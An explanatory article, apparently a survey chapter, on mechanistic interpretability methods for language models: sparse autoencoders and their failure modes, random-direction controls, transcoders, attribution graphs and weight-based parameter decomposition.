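A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find features that researchers have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from activation vectors alone, without labels, and researchers have hoped to use such sets to list the features of a whole model. But its usual training doesn't involve the later layers, so it doesn't establish whether those layers read the directions it finds.

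### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list f and then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each entry of f is the output of one unit. Papers often call the units "features", which assumes that they match the network's features. A unit has one row of W_enc and one bias, so it computes what a ReLU neuron computes and has the same limits. For example, it can't detect the exclusive-or of two features that the layer stores as directions. Its row is a readout direction, and its column in W_dec is a representation direction because the autoencoder adds that column to x̂ in proportion to the unit's output.

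In the earlier example, "cat" has the representation direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). An autoencoder with encoder rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), decoder columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), and no biases turns (5, 3) into the readings 2 for "cat" and 3 for "happy". It then rebuilds the input as 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3).

Training has to find such rows and columns without knowing the features. It minimises the average of

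|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum over i of fᵢ|dᵢ|),

where dᵢ is the column of unit i. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most units to zero on any one input, and λ sets the balance. Without the factor |dᵢ|, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making fᵢ small and dᵢ long.

The penalty also distorts the readings. If one unit with a column of length 1 represents a feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the unit reads 0.9 instead of 1. Shi and colleagues review several designs that reduce this problem. Gated autoencoders decide separately whether a unit is active and how strongly. At many points in the models tested, they needed about half as many active units for the same accuracy. However, human raters who didn't know which design they were judging found the units about equally interpretable.

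JumpReLU outputs the pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and zero otherwise. In the pentagon of five features, a ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removed the neighbours' false readings but lowered the correct one from 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 removes the false readings and leaves the correct one at 1. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest pre-activations for each input. Whether a TopK unit is active therefore depends on the other units' readings, but the output of a single neuron in the next layer can't depend on them.

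### Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

The best-known results are from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million units, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Eight months earlier, Anthropic researchers had used the method on a one-layer transformer. In the Sonnet autoencoders, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

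One unit responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Many units responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded both to code with security flaws and to abstract discussion of such flaws. Other units represented deception, flattery and the pursuit of power. Changing a unit's activity could change the model's output in line with the unit's apparent meaning.

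Those interventions show that later layers respond to a change along a unit's column, as they do to other steering vectors. They don't show that any later neuron has weights like the unit's row. Templeton and colleagues said that their collection of units was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether the units captured the model's computation. They also warned against reading much into a unit for deception, since a model can represent deception without acting deceptively.

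The number of units in an autoencoder isn't a count of features either. About 65% of the units in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Roughly 12 million units were active, but many of those may overlap. Shi and colleagues cite a warning, published with another large collection of autoencoders, that having 30 million units wouldn't show that there are 30 million features.

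### Splitting, absorption and leftover error

The activity penalty can favour the wrong units even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a layer stores "starts with S" along direction a and "is the word snake" along direction s, where a and s are perpendicular and have length 1. For "snake", separate units add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single unit with its column along a + s rebuilds the same vector and adds only 1.41. The unit for "starts with S" must then stay off for "snake", or the reconstruction would contain a twice. Its row can become a − s, which gives 1 for other words that start with S and 0 for "snake". A later neuron that uses the first letter would read along a instead.

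Researchers call this absorption. Shi and colleagues describe the Matryoshka autoencoder, a design that reduces it. Smaller subsets of the autoencoder's units must also rebuild the vector on their own. In a first-letter test on Gemma-2-2B, the design lowered a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. It had no clear advantage on board-game models whose features the researchers already knew. A related problem is splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one general unit with several narrower ones.

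Autoencoders trained from different random starts also differ on most of their units, as shown in work by Paulo and Belrose that Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) cite in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. If a network has a single list of features, at most one of two autoencoders with different units can match it fully.

The part of an activation vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can strongly affect the model's predictions. One test is to replace a layer's activation vectors with their reconstructions and measure how well the model still predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites such a result for one layer of GPT-4 and an autoencoder with 16 million units. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

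Shi and colleagues report a similar problem in Marks and colleagues' study of how Pythia-70M matches verbs to their subjects. About 100 units accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. But the study kept the reconstruction errors as extra components, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

Training data also seems to matter. In another study from the survey, Makelov and colleagues chose a task whose relevant attributes they knew from earlier work and built a reference set of directions for it in GPT-2 small. Autoencoders trained on text from that task did nearly as well as the reference set in tests that involved editing the activations. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse in every test, but they were also tuned less.

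### Controls with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. The data had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, 20 of them active on average, and each autoencoder had 3,200 units. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. In one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any column. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

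This artificial layer is unusually crowded. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions typically add about 0.45 of interference, so even with the correct directions, around 40 inactive features would have a weighted sum above 1. But crowding alone doesn't explain why the other designs failed, because TopK's success with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions.

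Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, along with three constrained versions. One kept every column at its random starting value. Another let the columns move, but only as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The third kept the rows random instead. In the paper's main comparisons, constrained autoencoders came close to fully trained ones:

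| Test | Fully trained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a unit's activity from a description in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The constraint still left the columns plenty of room to learn. A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can also reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Columns fixed at their random start did clearly worse, with an explained variance of 0.58 and an editing score of 0.57 to 0.62.

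The version with random rows is more relevant to what a network reads. Predicting a concept from one unit uses only the unit's output, so it tests the row and not the column. Random rows scored 0.65 on this test and trained rows scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some random readout will correlate with a profession or a language by chance. Descriptions in words separated the two better, since only about 30% of the units with random rows scored above 0.7. Trained rows therefore contain something that random ones lack, but a good score on these tests doesn't show that they match the network's own rows. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against autoencoders.

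Comparisons between models provide more favourable evidence. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks can hold identical features yet appear unrelated. If each network compresses the same n features into m dimensions at random, two standard measures of similarity are only about m/(m + n), or 0.09 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. In simulations, sparse autoencoders partly restored the missing similarity. In pretrained vision and language models, autoencoder units also matched across models better than raw activations did. This suggests that autoencoders undo some of the mixing that superposition causes. However, units could also match because both models process the same data, whether or not either model uses what the units detect.

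### What activation vectors can't show

Activation vectors alone can't determine which directions a network reads. Suppose two networks are identical up to some layer, but after it one reads only a feature f and the other reads only a feature g. Their activation vectors at that layer are the same for every input, so an autoencoder trained on them finds the same directions for both networks.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the research organisation Apollo Research, develops this objection by distinguishing features of the activations, which help describe how the vectors are distributed, from features of the model, which its computations use. The two can differ because activation vectors reflect the data. If two inputs to a model are always related in some complicated way, the relation will show up in its activations even if the model treats the inputs as independent.

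Activations also contain by-products of the network's own arithmetic. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer reads only their sum, which is |x|. The activation vector is (2, 0) for x = 2 and (0, 3) for x = −3. A sparse autoencoder will find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), since it then needs only one active unit to reconstruct any input's activations. It won't find (1, 1), the only direction the next layer reads. Intervening on the autoencoder's units wouldn't expose the problem, because raising either one also raises the sum that the next layer reads. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* states more generally that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations.

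In another of the post's examples, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. If colour and shape each add a vector of length 1, and these vectors are at right angles, the activity penalty for a blue square is 2 with separate units for colour and shape, but 1.41 with a single "blue square" unit. An autoencoder with four units will therefore tend to learn the four combinations, although no later layer reads them.

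Shi and colleagues report that, in a real model, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 units for a cluster around one direction along which the activations varied a lot. After the first token, replacing the activations' values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output. When training also took into account the output and the later layers' activations, the autoencoder used only two units for that cluster.

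One argument for autoencoders is that activation vectors should contain some evidence of how later layers use them, because training shapes each layer according to that use. In a comment on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of its authors agrees that the objection isn't conclusive. Researchers can also test each direction after finding it, but the |x| example shows that testing directions one at a time can miss the problem. The post proposes including more of the model in the search for directions.

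### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same formula as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. In the |x| example, it has to produce |x| times some output vector u. It can do this with two units, one for positive x and one for negative x, that both have u as their decoder column. This shows that the layer writes along u for either sign of x, which the autoencoder's two directions hid.

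Transcoders also make connections between layers easy to calculate. If unit i has the output fᵢ and the column dᵢ, its direct contribution to the pre-activation of a later unit with the row w is

fᵢ × (w·dᵢ).

Only fᵢ depends on the input. This is the same product as the virtual weights between neurons, and it ignores normalisation and treats attention as fixed. The connection between ordinary autoencoders on either side of a feed-forward layer would pass through that layer's activation functions and change with the input. Shi and colleagues point out that the product describes the transcoder, and that nobody has bounded how far it can differ from the connection in the real model.

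A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs without reading the same directions. Suppose the layer reads (1, 0), but every input in the data has the form (t, t). A transcoder that reads (0, 1) gives the right output on this data. The mistake appears only when one entry changes without the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compared how the outputs of layers and transcoders respond to small changes in the input. For a transcoder with ReLU units, this response is the sum of each active unit's column times its row, so a match means the transcoder reads and writes much the same directions as the layer.

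On Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two responses was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from units that had copied a single neuron, which reached 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reached about 0.05. Gemma's gated neurons take two weighted sums, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each unit's row with the sum and the difference of a neuron's two weight vectors. Across 13 transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, such copies were rare in early layers but typically accounted for around half of all unit activity in late layers, and for much more in some models.

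The copies were also the most reproducible units. Of a million units, only about 22,000 recurred in a second training run from a different random start, and about half of these were copies of neurons. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative outputs separately. In one kind of transcoder, the units that weren't copies stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48, though in another kind most active units moved much further. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the rows at neuron directions instead, 92% still resembled a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start. Reconstruction was barely worse, so the training objective evidently doesn't determine which directions the units learn.

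Transcoders can still be useful despite these findings. For about 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder unit was most active on the phrase itself, while the best neuron almost never was. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the original model represents these phrases as separate features. When they kept only a layer's most active neurons and trained a linear correction for its output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the layer's output was less accurate. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. The study tested only the response to small changes, and mostly in transcoders that cover one layer at a time.

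### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces a single prediction through a model in which transcoders have replaced the feed-forward layers. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder units, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens, and its edges are the direct contributions between them. Many of these graphs use cross-layer transcoders, whose units read at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This avoids learning the same unit again at every layer.

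Two scores measure how much a graph depends on the errors. The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that run through units instead of errors. The completeness score is the share of influence on the nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance, that doesn't come from errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 over 100 prompts for cross-layer transcoders whose layers share one budget of active units, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 when each layer has its own budget. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In vision models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that both kinds of transcoder worked well in late layers, but performance fell when they replaced every layer for every part of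 the image.

A high score means that units carry most of the traced influence, but they may not read what the original layers read. If one layer computes a feature and the next transforms it, a unit in a cross-layer transcoder can also write both results directly from the first layer, so the graph leaves out the second layer's step. In two such transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a unit wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They describe this result as preliminary.

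Some transcoder results hold up when researchers compare them with neurons. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, and these have close copies in three transcoders. Removing the copies' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing those of units with similar activity that were less closely aligned with the neurons had no strong effect.

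### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which determine what a layer reads. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent has one read direction v and one write direction u. If these vectors have the index c, the pre-activation of neuron j becomes

zⱼ = (sum over c of u_{c,j}(v_c·x)) + bⱼ,

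apart from the remainder. The two ReLU neurons that computed exclusive-or both had the weights (1, 1). A single subcomponent with v = (1, 1) and u = (1, 1) describes both, and shows that the layer reads only one direction.

A matrix can usually be written as such a sum in many ways. Suppose W passes two entries on unchanged, and each input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the subcomponents read (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one has to be active for each input. Subcomponents that read (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) also add up to W, but both have to be active. Training favors the first pair because the training objective rewards using few subcomponents per input. The data therefore influence which subcomponents are found, but the subcomponents must still add up to the network's actual weights.

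For each token, a second network estimates how important every subcomponent is, from 0 to 1. Training then switches the unimportant ones partly or fully off, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the model's output most, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. Two subcomponents may cancel, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output. Testing combinations forces the method to count both as important. It also discourages training from splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because some combinations would switch on several copies at once and make the output too large.

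Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method, which they call VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents in all and about 205 per token. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number available from half to four times the original, whereas in transcoders it rose almost in proportion to the number available. VPD and transcoders scored similarly on a test of how coherent their activating texts were. VPD reproduced the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts when each method used its standard training objective, but it had no clear lead when the objectives matched.

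The method can also describe attention. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both spread over several heads, together accounted for much of the first-middle layer's attention to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons. They replaced its write direction to raise the score of the letter "o", aiming to turn every emoticon into a surprised face. Such an edit requires knowing when the subcomponent is active and what it writes.

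The decomposition is far from exact. With all subcomponents switched on, the model predicts text as well as the original did after 82% of its training. With only the important ones on, it does as well as the original did after 8% to 12%. Subcomponents that the method rates as unimportant can still matter together, so the output withstands only mild attacks. After a 20-step search for the most damaging combination of them, the KL divergence from the original predictions (a standard measure of the difference between probabilities) was 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25.

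A small graph can be misleading for the same reason. After an opening angle bracket and "u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket. A graph with 14 subcomponents reproduced this prediction when all the others were off, but failed when the researchers switched others partly back on in the most damaging way. A graph built to survive such changes needed 158 subcomponents. As Shi and colleagues note, parameter decomposition has worked only at smaller scales than autoencoders have, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.
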